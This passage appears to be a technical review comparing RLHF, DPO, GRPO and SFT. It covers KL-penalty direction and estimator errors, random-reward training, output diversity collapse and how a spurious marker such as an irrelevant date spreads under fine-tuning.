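DPO still ends up at the same exponential target as RLHF if the model fits the labels exactly, the Bradley-Terry formula describes the labellers, and the comparisons cover the answers the model might give. In RLHF, the reward model scores whatever the model writes, including answers unlike any in the comparisons. DPO trains only on the offline comparisons, so it gets no feedback on such answers, and a marker that appears only in them could become more common without affecting the loss.

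Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, add a condition on the reference policy. For every pair with a preferred answer y_w and a rejected answer y_l, they require

log( π_ref(y_w)/π_ref(y_l) ) > −( R(y_w) − R(y_l) ) / β

In other words, the RLHF optimum must give the preferred answer a higher probability. Suppose the reference policy gives an answer with a date 20 times as often as a better answer without one, so that the left-hand side is −3.0. Suppose also that labellers prefer the answer without the date 73% of the time, which corresponds to a reward gap of 1. At β = 0.1 the condition holds, and the RLHF optimum makes the better answer about 1,100 times as likely as the one with the date. At β = 0.5 the condition fails because the penalty outweighs the reward, and the answer with the date is still 2.7 times as likely as the better one.

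According to Yang and colleagues, when the condition fails, RLHF leaves the model preferring the worse answer to keep it near the reference policy, whereas DPO trains it to improve on the reference policy's ranking. The DPO loss can then fall while the model still prefers the wrong answer, for example if the dated answer goes from 20 times as likely as the correct one to 5 times as likely.

The claim seems too strong for the ideal case. If the data contains both labels for a pair in the proportions 73 to 27, the DPO loss is lowest at exactly the RLHF optimum, with the dated answer 2.7 times as likely. The two methods give different results when each pair has only one label, which is common. The DPO loss on that pair then keeps falling as the margin grows, so the result depends on when the developer stops training.

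Yang and colleagues also argue that the gradient weakens during training and can leave the model stuck. In this example at β = 0.5, the factor that scales the gradient falls from 0.50 at the start to 0.18 when the two answers become equally likely, which would slow training but not stop it.

Developers who check their models with reward accuracy can miss spurious features, because it measures only improvement over the reference policy. A model could score 100% and still put dates in most of its answers. Yang and colleagues propose a constraint that pushes the model to favour the preferred answer outright. They also cite work by Shi and colleagues (2025) in which DPO prioritised behaviours that were easy to tell apart statistically over those that people valued. This result fits the view that ease of learning matters more than the divergence.

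### Why reinforcement learning forgets less

In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen and colleagues found that models forget less under reinforcement learning than under SFT, which conflicts with the simple picture of mode-seeking. They trained each Llama or Qwen model on one of three tasks, following instructions (IFEval), general knowledge (MMLU) or arithmetic puzzles (Countdown), and tested it on the other two and on maths and safety. SFT used correct responses from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, and reinforcement learning used GRPO with a reward of 1 for a correct answer. The table shows the gain on the trained task and the average loss on the others, in percentage points, where a negative loss is an improvement.

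| Model | Task | SFT: gain | SFT: loss elsewhere | GRPO: gain | GRPO: loss elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Instructions | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Knowledge | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Puzzles | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Instructions | 24.2 | 5.6 | 17.0 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Knowledge | 9.4 | 14.6 | 8.4 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Puzzles | 10.4 | 29.2 | 29.2 | −0.3 |

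A lower learning rate reduced forgetting under SFT, but the model then learned less of the new task, even with more epochs.

Their comparison of GRPO with SFT on the starting model's own correct answers is more informative about the divergence. With a weak penalty, this form of SFT has nearly the same target as GRPO but approaches it through the forward KL. At similar gains, it still caused much more forgetting than GRPO did.

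Fresh samples seem to explain most of this difference, even though it looks like an effect of direction. When the model wrote a new set of training answers at the start of each epoch, SFT learned the new task at least about as well as it did on the larger model's responses and forgot little or nothing, although each step still only raised the likelihood of correct answers. The two explanations can't be separated completely, because if the model writes new answers before every step, SFT on the correct ones has the same gradient as reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 or 0 and no penalty.

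*RL's Razor* compared SFT with GRPO on maths, science questions and tool use with Qwen 2.5 3B, and also on a robot task. It used no KL penalty and trained dozens of models with different settings to compare each method's best trade-offs. The models trained with GRPO again lost little of their earlier ability. The best predictor of forgetting was the KL divergence from the starting model to the trained one, measured on the new task.

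The clearest evidence came from a small network that had to label each handwritten digit with any digit of the same parity. For an image of a 4, the labels 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8 were all correct, so many output distributions were equally accurate. When forgetting on a second task, recognising clothes, was plotted against the KL divergence, both methods followed the same curve (R² = 0.96). The relationship was weaker in the language models (R² = 0.71), and Chen and colleagues report that it did not always hold in their experiments.

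In the digit task, the researchers also computed which correct labels were closest in KL to the network's existing outputs. SFT on those labels caused less forgetting than reinforcement learning did. SFT on the outputs of a network trained with reinforcement learning matched that network's trade-off. With suitable data, likelihood training can therefore be as conservative as reinforcement learning, or more so.

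*RL's Razor* adds a theorem that policy-gradient training with a right-or-wrong reward converges, under certain conditions, to the fully correct policy closest to the starting model. In the four-response example, this would leave dates in 80% of correct answers. Under Sinha and colleagues' equation, that share instead moves towards 100%. The results differ because the theorem treats training as repeatedly filtering the model's answers and fitting what remains, whereas Sinha and colleagues follow small gradient steps on the scores. Real training takes gradient steps, so the theorem may overstate how well the original proportions survive.

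These studies are about forgetting across prompts, while the prediction about majority and minority markers is about different answers to the same prompt. A model can keep all its knowledge of history while it learns to put a date in every maths answer. Low forgetting therefore doesn't show that reinforcement learning preserves variety within a task, though it does fit the earlier suggestion that training on a model's own answers mostly amplifies habits the model already has.

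### Does the code compute the intended penalty?

In practice, developers can't sum over all possible answers, so they estimate the KL penalty from answers that the model has sampled. With ρ = π_ref(y)/π(y), three common estimates are

K1 = −log ρ

K2 = ½ · (log ρ)²

K3 = ρ − 1 − log ρ

The K1 and K3 estimators both equal the reverse KL on average, and K3 is usually less noisy. K2 is slightly biased. Tang and Munos (2025), in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, point out that an accurate estimate of the penalty can still give the wrong gradient. The reverse KL depends on the model through both the log-ratio and the answers the model samples. If the code adds the estimate to the loss and uses automatic differentiation, the gradient accounts only for the log-ratio.

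For K1, the resulting gradient is zero on average, so the penalty only adds noise. For K3, it is the gradient of KL(π_ref ‖ π), the forward KL (Tang and Munos call this the reverse KL because they start from the opposite convention). K2 gives the right gradient, although it is the only one of the three estimates that is biased. Tang and Munos found the problem in published pseudocode, including GRPO's, and in open-source training libraries.

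The effect on a marker depends on how far the model has moved from the reference policy. Suppose the reference policy includes a date in half of its answers. The table shows how strongly, on average, each version of the penalty pulls the model's date rate back towards 50% when β = 1.

| Model's date rate | Intended reverse-KL penalty | K1 in the loss | K3 in the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 0.010 | 0 | 0.010 |
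| 80% | 0.222 | 0 | 0.300 |
| 99% | 0.045 | 0 | 0.490 |

The intended penalty and the accidental forward-KL penalty are almost the same near the reference policy. When 99% of answers contain a date, the accidental penalty pulls the policy back about eleven times as hard as the intended one. But much of that pull comes from the rare answers without a date, so with few samples the policy gets occasional large corrections.

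Tang and Munos saw both situations in language models. When they trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on maths, the correct gradient and the K3 version gave similar results, probably because the model stayed close to its reference policy. When they distilled a 70-billion-parameter model into an 8-billion-parameter one, the two models started far apart. The correct gradient steadily reduced the reverse KL, while the K3 version made little progress.

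They also describe an error in many programs, which compute a separate penalty for each token and ignore how that token changes the text that follows. If a date early in the answer leads the model into a passage the reference policy would rarely write, the penalty on the date doesn't reflect this.

*A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron et al., 2025) tested the KL estimators K1 and K3 on Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. It either added the estimator to the loss or subtracted it from the reward.

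| Estimate | Where it enters | Gradient of the reverse KL | Training |
|---|---|---|---|
| K1 | Reward | Correct on average | Stable |
| K1 | Loss | Zero on average | Often unstable |
| K3 | Reward | Wrong | Partial or complete collapse |
| K3 | Loss | Wrong; acts as a forward KL at each token | Stable |

K1 in the reward gave better results than the other stable version. For Qwen at β = 0.05, accuracy was 6% higher in relative terms on maths and 19% higher on college science questions. For Llama, it was 16% and 4% higher. This is close to a comparison of penalties in the two directions, but Shah and colleagues measured accuracy, not reliance on shortcuts.

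An experiment reported as using a reverse-KL penalty may therefore have used a forward-KL penalty, or effectively no penalty. When the reward is flawed, that difference can greatly change how common a marker becomes, as in the four-response example. Anyone comparing such experiments would need to check the code as well as the stated objective.

### Do runs approach the optimum?

Training on random rewards is a simple test of how well the target predicts the outcome of training. If a coin toss determines each reward, every answer has the same expected reward. The optimum is then the reference policy if there is a KL penalty, and all policies are equally good if there isn't, so neither objective favors changing the model.

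*Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li et al., 2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO and random rewards, and its accuracy on the MATH-500 benchmark rose by 21.4 percentage points. Rewarding correct answers raised it by 29.1 points. The paper's first version also reported gains of 24.1 points from rewarding incorrect answers and 13.8 from rewarding only the format. Other models, including Llama 3 and OLMo 2, often gained nothing.

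The share of the Qwen model's solutions that reasoned in code, without running it, rose from 65% to over 90%. Lambert, who co-wrote the study, writes in Interconnects' *Reinforcement learning with random rewards actually works with Qwen 2.5* that the use of code rose and fell with accuracy during training. Reasoning in code may help these models, unlike an irrelevant date. But the random reward did not favour it, which shows that a feature can spread without any advantage in the reward.

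Shao and colleagues trace the effect to clipping, a safeguard in GRPO that limits how much one update can change a token's probability. With the usual setting, the update stops pushing a token's probability up once it reaches 1.2 times its old value. A token with a probability of 0.05 reaches this limit at 0.06. For a token at 0.85, the limit would be 1.02, which is impossible to reach because a probability can't exceed 1. Random rewards push tokens up and down equally often, but clipping limits the gains of rare tokens more than those of common ones. Over many updates, this could strengthen the model's existing habits.

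*Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) accepts this mechanism but argues that it brought out memorised answers rather than a useful way of reasoning. According to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on unreliable rewards, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete 54.6% of MATH-500 problems when given only the first 60% of each, compared with 3.8% for Llama3.1-8B. On a clean benchmark, only correct rewards gave stable gains. Contamination could therefore explain much of the gain in accuracy without explaining the increase in code.

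In *Exploration vs Exploitation*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025; not the group that wrote *Retaining by Doing*) dispute the role of clipping. They repeated the training with nearly the same settings and no KL penalty. Clipping affected at most 0.2% of tokens. Runs without it often improved, while runs with it sometimes got worse. They also calculated that the clipping correction was at least 17 times smaller than the rest of the update. This calculation is weaker evidence than the runs without clipping, because the rest of the update is noise that averages out under random rewards, whereas a small bias can add up over hundreds of steps.

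Their explanation is that strong models benefit more. A version of Llama-8B distilled from a reasoning model rose from 65.6% to 76.6% on MATH-500 within 100 steps of unclipped training, before its gradients exploded at around step 150. It also improved with clipping. A smaller Qwen-Math model did not show similar gains, and the 7-billion-parameter Qwen-Math model made little progress when trained on harder problems.

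To explain this, *Exploration vs Exploitation* calculates how much useful signal a group of answers loses when rewards are random. If n of G answers are correct, the expected loss is n(G − n)/G. With 16 answers, this is 4 when half are correct and 1.75 when 14 are. But the expected loss equals the signal that correct rewards would have provided, so random rewards provide no useful signal on average. The formula can therefore explain why random rewards do less damage to strong models, but not why those models improve.

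The same study found that clipping changes how varied the model's output is. With random rewards, entropy fell in clipped runs and rose in unclipped ones, and accuracy could improve in either case. For a model that chooses between two options without clipping, the researchers calculate that entropy falls on average if each option has a probability between 17.6% and 82.4%, and rises if the split is more uneven. By this calculation, random rewards would tend to make a date rate of 60% more one-sided and a rate of 95% less one-sided, even though the rewards don't favor the marker and nothing limits what the model can represent.

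Two later results also suggest that clipping is not the whole explanation. *Surrogate Signals from Format and Length* (2025) rewarded only the format and length of maths answers and still obtained large gains with clipping switched off, though that reward was not random. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) gave two starting models the same answers and random rewards, and one changed much more than the other. It also trained a version of OLMo-2 on strings of random tokens in place of questions, and the outcome differed sharply depending on whether the strings came with an instruction to solve a maths problem.

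*Checking the Checkers* considers the question open because the studies used different prompts, clipping settings and models. Their results do agree that the starting model matters a great deal. This supports the emphasis on the reference policy in the view that the target decides, but it weakens the case for using the exact optimum to predict where a particular run will end. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao and colleagues recommend routinely including a run with random rewards as a control. In a study of shortcuts, such a run would show how much a marker spreads during training when the reward does not favour it.

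## What happens to diversity when the divergence or the data changes

In an early comparison, *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023) found that RLHF generalised better than SFT to new inputs but gave less varied output. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) note in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* that answers became more alike both for a single prompt and across prompts. This would be expected if the forward KL covers a target and the reverse KL concentrates on part of it. But SFT and RLHF also differ in their data, targets and source of training text. Later experiments changed fewer of these factors at once.

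### Changing the penalty

DPO assumes a reverse-KL penalty. *Beyond Reverse KL* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) extends DPO to other f-divergences. An f-divergence averages a convex function f of the ratio u = π/π_ref over the reference policy's answers. At the optimum, the reward of an answer equals β · f′(u) plus a constant. For the reverse KL, f(u) = u log u, which gives the β · log u of ordinary DPO. For the forward KL, f(u) = −log u, which gives −β/u.

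The forward-KL version of f-DPO can reach the same margin as ordinary DPO without lowering a rejected answer's probability as far. If the preferred answer keeps its original probability, a margin of 9β requires cutting the rejected answer's probability to a tenth of its original value with forward KL, but to about 1/8,100 with ordinary DPO. However, the two versions have different optima, so a gain in variety could come from the new target rather than from a mass-covering approximation of the old one.

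In *The Choice of Divergence*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) blame the reverse KL for falling pass@k in RLVR and propose Diversity-Preserving Hybrid RL (DPH-RL), which uses other divergences. Before training, the starting model answers each problem eight times. Problems it solves at least six times (seven for a Qwen model) go into a "near-perfect" set if one further sampled answer is also correct. Most of the rest go into an "exploration" set.

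On the exploration problems, the model trains on the reward with no penalty. On the near-perfect problems, it only minimises a divergence from the starting model, computed on the stored correct answers. With the forward KL, this amounts to SFT on those answers. Another version uses the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which compares each of the two distributions with their average.

Li and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to write database queries on the BIRD dataset and also tested it on Spider, which uses other databases. The table shows the percentage of problems solved in one attempt and in 16.

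| Training | BIRD, one answer | BIRD, pass@16 | Spider, one answer | Spider, pass@16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.4 | 75.0 | 71.0 | 93.2 |
| GRPO, no penalty | 58.5 | 67.7 | 73.0 | 80.6 |
| Reverse-KL penalty | 60.0 | 71.8 | 71.0 | 80.6 |
| DPH-RL, forward KL | 60.4 | 71.6 | 77.4 | 85.7 |
| DPH-RL, Jensen-Shannon | 62.8 | 72.4 | 76.0 | 84.1 |

On BIRD, the forward and reverse KL gave almost the same pass@16. DPH-RL had a clear advantage only on the unfamiliar databases. Li and colleagues report that models trained with the reverse KL or with no penalty could still solve only about 85% of the problems they had solved before. The reverse KL preserved more of these problems than unpenalised GRPO on BIRD and about as many on Spider, so it did not cause this loss by itself.

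Results in mathematics were also mixed. Li and colleagues gave maths problems to the models trained on database queries. The average of several pass@k scores, 60.4% before training, fell to 48.5% with the reverse KL and 52.4% with unpenalised GRPO, but rose to 61.0% with forward-KL DPH-RL. When they trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on maths itself, the average rose under every method, from 65.4% to 67.7% with unpenalised GRPO, 68.0% with the reverse KL and 70.4% with forward-KL DPH-RL.

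One of their smaller experiments bears more directly on spurious features. They built a model that wrote database queries in five styles, recognisable from how the answer began. They then trained it further and sampled 32 answers per question. With a reverse-KL penalty, most answers used a single style, whereas the forward KL preserved several. This matches the prediction that mode-seeking training makes one incidental feature nearly universal.

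Factors other than mode-seeking could also explain this result. If all the styles earned equal rewards, the exact optimum under a reverse-KL penalty would preserve their original proportions. One style may have been more accurate, or it may have gained an early lead that training then amplified, as in Sinha and colleagues' analysis. DPH-RL also kept training the model on its old answers, which could preserve the styles directly.

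### What else DPH-RL changes

DPH-RL differs from the reverse-KL run in more than the divergence. It removes the penalty on hard problems, takes easy problems out of reward training and replays correct answers from the starting model. Some of the paper's other runs help separate the effects of these changes.

With a weight of only 0.01 on the Jensen-Shannon term, there was almost no replay, but reward training still excluded the easy problems. Pass@16 was 68.1% on BIRD and 80.8% on Spider, about the same as for GRPO, so leaving out easy problems was not enough to raise it. Increasing the weight to 0.2 while keeping the same divergence raised pass@16 on BIRD by 4.3 points, whereas forward and reverse KL differed by only 0.2 points.

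More replay preserved more variety but lowered single-answer accuracy. When Li and colleagues used every problem for both reward training and replay, pass@16 on BIRD rose to 76.6%, above the starting model's 75.0%. Single-answer accuracy fell to 57.4%, below GRPO's 58.5%.

The runs with α-divergences better isolate the effect of the divergence, because they appear to use the same split and stored answers. As α rose from 0.2 to 0.8, closer to the forward KL, pass@16 rose from 69.1% to 70.4% on BIRD and from 80.1% to 83.6% on Spider. With the forward KL itself, it reached 71.6% and 85.7%. This suggests the divergence matters when the rest of the method stays the same, though less than the full comparison implies.

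The gradients may explain this. Training on an f-divergence pulls up the log-probability of a stored answer in proportion to −u · f′(u), where u is again the answer's current probability relative to the reference policy. We can choose f so that this pull is zero at u = 1 without changing the divergence. With that choice, the pulls are as follows.

| Relative probability u | Forward KL | Reverse KL | Jensen-Shannon |
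|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.10 |
| 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.23 | 0.09 |
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.05 | 0.02 |

The forward KL corrects the model most strongly on answers it has almost stopped giving, while the reverse KL's correction weakens as an answer becomes rare. The Jensen-Shannon divergence's correction also weakens, but the version of DPH-RL that uses it preserved nearly as much variety as the forward-KL version. Replay may therefore work mainly by correcting the model before an answer becomes rare, which doesn't require a divergence that heavily penalizes missing answers.

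### Matching rewards within a group of answers

*Beyond Mode Collapse* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) also traces lost diversity to the reverse KL. Its method, Distribution-Matching Policy Optimization (DMPO), adds a term to GRPO that compares the answers in each sampled group. An answer's target share of the group is proportional to exp(R/T), where R is its reward and T is a temperature. If T = 1 and a group has two correct answers (reward 1) and two wrong ones (reward 0), the target share is 36.6% for each correct answer and 13.4% for each wrong one. The model's own shares are computed from its average log-probability per token, so long answers are not at a disadvantage.

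The loss is the squared difference between the two sets of shares, although the paper presents this as an approximation to forward-KL training. All the answers come from the current model. If the model has stopped writing answers without dates, none enter the group and the loss cannot bring them back, whereas a forward KL to a fixed target could.

Li, Li and colleagues tested DMPO on optimisation problems such as finding a short route through many cities. They scored each valid solution relative to one from a conventional solver and gave invalid solutions zero. DMPO averaged 43.9% and GRPO averaged 40.1%. On a version of the problems with images, DMPO averaged 43.1%, GRPO 38.4%, and FlowRL, which uses the reverse KL to approach a similar reward-based target, 38.9%. On six maths benchmarks, average accuracy was 44.5% with DMPO and 42.5% with GRPO.

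Li, Li and colleagues infer better exploration from these gains in solution quality. However, the DMPO model had lower entropy than the GRPO model, so its output was not more varied by that measure. In another run, the researchers replaced the squared error with a Jensen-Shannon divergence, and the model scored 38.6% on the problems with images, hardly better than GRPO. DMPO may be a useful training method, but these results provide little evidence about whether the forward KL preserves variety.

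### Changing the data

Karouzos and colleagues studied the effect of data in the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 models, whose developers released a checkpoint after each training stage. The Think and Instruct models both went through SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning. The SFT data for Think was about 2.3 million reasoning examples from two teacher models. Instruct started from the Think SFT model and trained on about 2.2 million examples without written-out reasoning, drawn from a wider range of sources. The RL-Zero models went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning.

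For each of 15 tasks, Karouzos and colleagues sampled 16 answers per prompt and used a sentence-embedding model to measure how far apart the answers were in meaning. They removed the reasoning first, so the measure covers only final answers. The table shows the average change at each stage as a percentage of the base model's diversity.

| Models | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Diversity kept |
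|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | – | – | −7 | 93% |

The two figures for SFT are not independent, because Instruct began from the Think SFT model. That model had 38% of the base model's diversity, and Instruct's own round of SFT raised this to 62%. SFT therefore reduced diversity sharply with the first dataset and partly restored it with the second, although both rounds minimised a forward KL. A mass-covering method covers only what is in its target, so if both teachers put a date in every answer, the best forward-KL fit would do the same.

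DPO removed much more diversity from Instruct than from Think. Karouzos and colleagues attribute this mainly to the starting models, since Think had little diversity left. They argue from the gradient that DPO changes a collapsed model less because such a model barely distinguishes preferred from rejected answers. But the preference data also differed. The Instruct data added longer conversations and pairs chosen by an AI judge, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the starting model from that of the data.

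The RL-Zero result suggests that reward-based training doesn't always destroy diversity, but these models may not have changed much. They solved between 50% and 61% of the GSM8K grade-school maths problems at the first attempt, compared with 56% for the base model, 80% for Instruct and 93% for Think. In creative writing, which their training didn't reward, they kept nearly all of the base model's diversity, and an AI judge preferred their stories to the base model's only about half the time. The type of reward also mattered. Models rewarded for following instructions kept 99% of the base model's diversity on average, and those rewarded for working code kept 88%.

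Karouzos and colleagues also tested whether writing out a chain of reasoning makes the final answers more alike, by having the Think models answer without reasoning. This lowered accuracy on the harder tasks but did not restore diversity, so the loss seems to come from what the models learned rather than from the format of their output.

### Fewer wrong answers or fewer kinds of right answer

A model's answers can become less varied simply because fewer of them are wrong. To account for this, Karouzos and colleagues measured the average distance in meaning between answers to the same prompt, first for all the answers and then for only the correct ones. If training lowers the first measure from 0.30 to 0.10 and the second from 0.20 to 0.10, the drop among correct answers is half the total drop. They would count that half as genuine narrowing and the other half as the removal of wrong answers.

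| Task | Share of the drop that is genuine narrowing |
|---|---|
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 83% |
| Maths (three benchmarks) | 57–64% |
| Programming (MBPP) | 38% |
| Programming (HumanEval) | under 10% |

These shares depend on the measure of diversity. On HumanEval, hardly any of the drop in semantic diversity was genuine narrowing, but measures designed for code still showed that Think's correct programs were similar in structure. A sentence-embedding model may miss differences between programs that do the same thing. It could also miss a spurious feature such as an extra date, which barely changes an answer's meaning.

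Huang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms*, make a similar split for entropy. If a is the model's accuracy on a prompt, its entropy is

H = h(a) + a · H_correct + (1 − a) · H_wrong

Here h(a) is the entropy of whether the answer is correct, which is at most log 2. The entropies H_correct and H_wrong measure variety within the correct and the wrong answers. Huang and colleagues found that H_wrong was usually several times larger than H_correct.

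Suppose H_correct is 20 and H_wrong is 60. If accuracy rises from 50% to 90% and neither value changes, total entropy falls by 40%, from 40.7 to 24.3, even though the correct answers are as varied as before. A fall in entropy during successful training is therefore weak evidence that a model has settled on one solution or adopted a shortcut.

However, the formula can't explain a fall in pass@k at large k. If a model becomes more accurate on every problem, pass@k rises for every k. So when pass@k falls, the model must have become less likely to solve some problems, even if its average accuracy has improved.

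### Losing diversity in long training runs

In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) observed such a fall in training without a KL penalty. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on maths problems for 20 epochs. Between epochs 5 and 20, average pass@1 on two harder benchmarks rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

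Their explanation starts from the formula for pass@k, which is 1 − (1 − s)^k for a problem that the model solves with probability s. Its slope with respect to s is k(1 − s)^(k−1). At a success rate of one in eight, pass@256 is already almost 100%. Further training on such a problem can barely raise pass@256, but it can still concentrate the model on the correct answers it samples most often. During training, the share of problems that the model solved in at least seven of eight attempts rose from 16.0% to 64.3%.

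Chen, Zheng and colleagues tested this by training only on problems that the model solved a given number of times in eight attempts. Training on problems it never solved raised pass@256 above the starting model's level on the harder benchmarks, while training on problems it solved more often tended to lower it. During ordinary training, the model also became able to solve some problems that the starting model had failed in all 256 attempts, but it lost the ability to solve a larger number of others.

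Simple changes to the training schedule recovered much of the loss. The table gives results on the MinervaMath benchmark for a method that puts less weight on correct answers than on wrong ones.

| Training | Pass@1 | Pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24.4% | 80.9% |
| 20 epochs | 38.9% | 77.9% |
| 5 epochs | 36.0% | 79.4% |
| Skipping problems solved in at least 6 of 8 attempts | 35.0% | 80.8% |

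Each remedy lowered single-answer accuracy. All the experiments used one training set and models of about 7 billion parameters, so the best stopping point could differ with other data or model sizes. Still, the experiments show that the length of training and the choice of problems affect diversity even when the divergence stays the same.

The same process could make a marker, such as a date, more common. In the four-response example, the share of correct answers containing dates rose steadily under Sinha and colleagues' equation, even after accuracy had passed 90%.

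Huang and colleagues point to another cause, sampling noise. An ideal update with a right-or-wrong reward would leave the relative proportions of the correct answers to a prompt unchanged. Real updates use only a few sampled answers, so the proportions shift at random, and the next update starts from the shifted model.

An extreme case shows how the shifts accumulate. Suppose all answers are correct, half of them contain a date, and in each round the model writes 16 answers and then matches their date rate exactly. The expected rate stays at 50%, but the chance that only one of two answers contains a date is multiplied by 15/16 each round. After 50 rounds, that chance has fallen from 50% to about 2%, so in almost every run, either all answers contain a date or none do. If the initial rate were 80%, about four in five runs would end with a date in every answer. Real updates are much smaller,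 so any such drift would take longer.

Huang and colleagues prove that expected entropy falls if entropy is a concave function of the model's parameters over the range that each update can reach. For a yes-or-no choice controlled by one score, entropy is concave only when the probability of "yes" is between 17.6% and 82.4%, the range that *Exploration vs Exploitation* calculated for random rewards. The result therefore does not mean that every rare feature will disappear.

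In experiments by Huang and colleagues, methods that made the gradient less noisy, such as subtracting the average reward of a group, slowed the loss of entropy. They also designed a penalty called Conditional KL, which penalizes changes in the mix of correct answers. For each correct answer in a group, it takes log(π/π_ref) and subtracts the average over all the correct answers. If every correct answer becomes twice as likely, the penalty is zero. Suppose instead that a group has two correct answers, and the one with a date becomes three times as likely while the one without becomes half as likely. The values are then about +0.90 and −0.90, and the penalty pushes the model back towards the original mix.

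They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on maths either with this conditional penalty or with an ordinary KL penalty. At strengths that preserved similar variety among correct answers, the conditional penalty consistently gave higher accuracy over 20 epochs. Training without a penalty did better on problems similar to the training data, but its pass@k collapsed on much harder ones. The conditional penalty is a reverse KL between the correct answers of the current model and those of the reference policy. It preserves variety because it holds the proportions of correct answers steady while allowing accuracy to rise.

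### What the results say about direction

Reverse KL is also associated with more variety in supervised training. Li, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Preserving Diversity in Supervised Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, note that ordinary SFT takes probability away from every token except the one in the example, even from sensible alternatives. Their method, GEM, takes more from the tokens to which the model gives high probability and less from the others. Suppose four tokens have probabilities of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and the third is the one in the example. SFT changes their scores in proportion to −0.40, −0.30, +0.80 and −0.10. With the setting used in the main experiments, GEM changes them in proportion to −0.46, −0.31, +0.83 and −0.06.

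Li, Chen and colleagues prove that GEM's solution minimises a reverse KL to the data minus a bonus for entropy. With the same setting, this means raising each probability in the data to the power 0.7 and rescaling. If the choice to include a date depended on one token, and 90% of the examples included a date, GEM's best fit would include one 82% of the time. The target would be 90% under ordinary SFT, and higher under a mode-seeking fit to the data.

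When Llama-3.1-8B was fine-tuned on chat data with both methods, the entropy of its output was 0.76 with GEM and 0.42 with SFT. On HumanEval, GEM solved 82.5% of the problems within 100 attempts, compared with 75.5% for SFT, but they were almost equal with a single attempt. The two methods have different optima because of GEM's entropy bonus, not the direction of the KL. The GEM paper notes that without the bonus, the forward and reverse KL lead language models to the same solution.

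The α-divergence runs in *The Choice of Divergence* are the best evidence here that the direction of the KL matters. Moving towards the forward KL preserved more solutions, while the rest of the method apparently stayed the same. The effect was modest and concerned whether the model kept its old answers, not which features it learned. Elsewhere, diversity fell sharply under a forward KL when the data came from two teachers, and a reverse KL preserved diversity when it was applied only to correct answers or combined with an entropy bonus.

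This makes the direction of the divergence a poor guide to which spurious features a model will learn, unless one also knows the target and how training approaches it. SFT could lead a model to date every answer because every training example has a date, and reinforcement learning could do the same because dated answers gained an early lead. The style experiment comes closest of these studies to testing an incidental feature, but it recorded only how often each style appeared, not whether the model relied on the style to produce a correct query.

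## Which shortcuts SFT and preference training learn from the same data

Shuieh and colleagues, who devised the example of the irrelevant dates, compared SFT, DPO and KTO on the same contaminated data. They used each method to fine-tune instruction-tuned Llama models with 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters on nine datasets, at both 10% and 90% contamination, which produced 162 trained models.

### Two kinds of contamination

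The datasets cover school arithmetic, questions about passages, and writing under constraints. In six of them, the contaminated good answers share a feature that the bad answers lack, such as a date or the word "number". Shuieh and colleagues call this "feature ambiguity", because a model could learn either the shared feature or what makes an answer right.

The other three datasets have "distributional narrowness", meaning that the contaminated examples come from only a small part of the task. In one arithmetic dataset, all the contaminated problems have answers between 1 and 5. In one of these problems, the number of baseball cards comes to 20, and the model then has to divide it by 20, which gives 1. In a dataset of questions about passages, the good answer to every contaminated question is "no answer".

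Shuieh and colleagues then tested the models on a broader range of questions. They used GPT-4o mini to judge the answers about passages and simple rules to check the rest. The table gives accuracy in per cent, averaged over the three model sizes, first at 10% contamination and then at 90%.

| Task and contamination | SFT | KTO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passages: common words | 46.6 → 46.9 | 31.1 → 30.6 | 30.5 → 30.7 |
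| Passages: dates | 39.9 → 42.3 | 30.4 → 31.7 | 31.1 → 30.2 |
| Passages: answers only from the last 70% of the text | 43.9 → 32.0 | 30.2 → 29.0 | 30.5 → 30.1 |
| Passages: "no answer" | 46.5 → 10.8 | 30.7 → 20.0 | 30.9 → 28.4 |
| Arithmetic: common words | 55.1 → 56.7 | 80.2 → 80.7 | 77.5 → 78.1 |
| Arithmetic: answers from 1 to 5 | 53.8 → 64.3 | 80.0 → 75.1 | 78.7 → 77.9 |
| Writing: three-word vocabulary | 38.5 → 32.9 | 38.4 → 39.9 | 40.1 → 37.1 |

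The two remaining writing datasets were too hard to be informative. SFT scored zero on both, and no method averaged above 14%.

SFT did best on most questions about passages, usually scoring about 40–48%, compared with 30–34% for the preference-based methods, DPO and KTO. Those methods did much better than SFT on arithmetic. Shuieh and colleagues suspect that imitating a whole reference answer helps a model attend to the passage, while comparing right and wrong solutions helps it tell good reasoning steps from bad ones.

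More contamination often made little difference, and accuracy after SFT rose 10 points when 90% of the arithmetic problems had small answers. If the other contaminated problems also contain an extra step like the division by 20, they may have been useful practice.

### Did the models use the marker?

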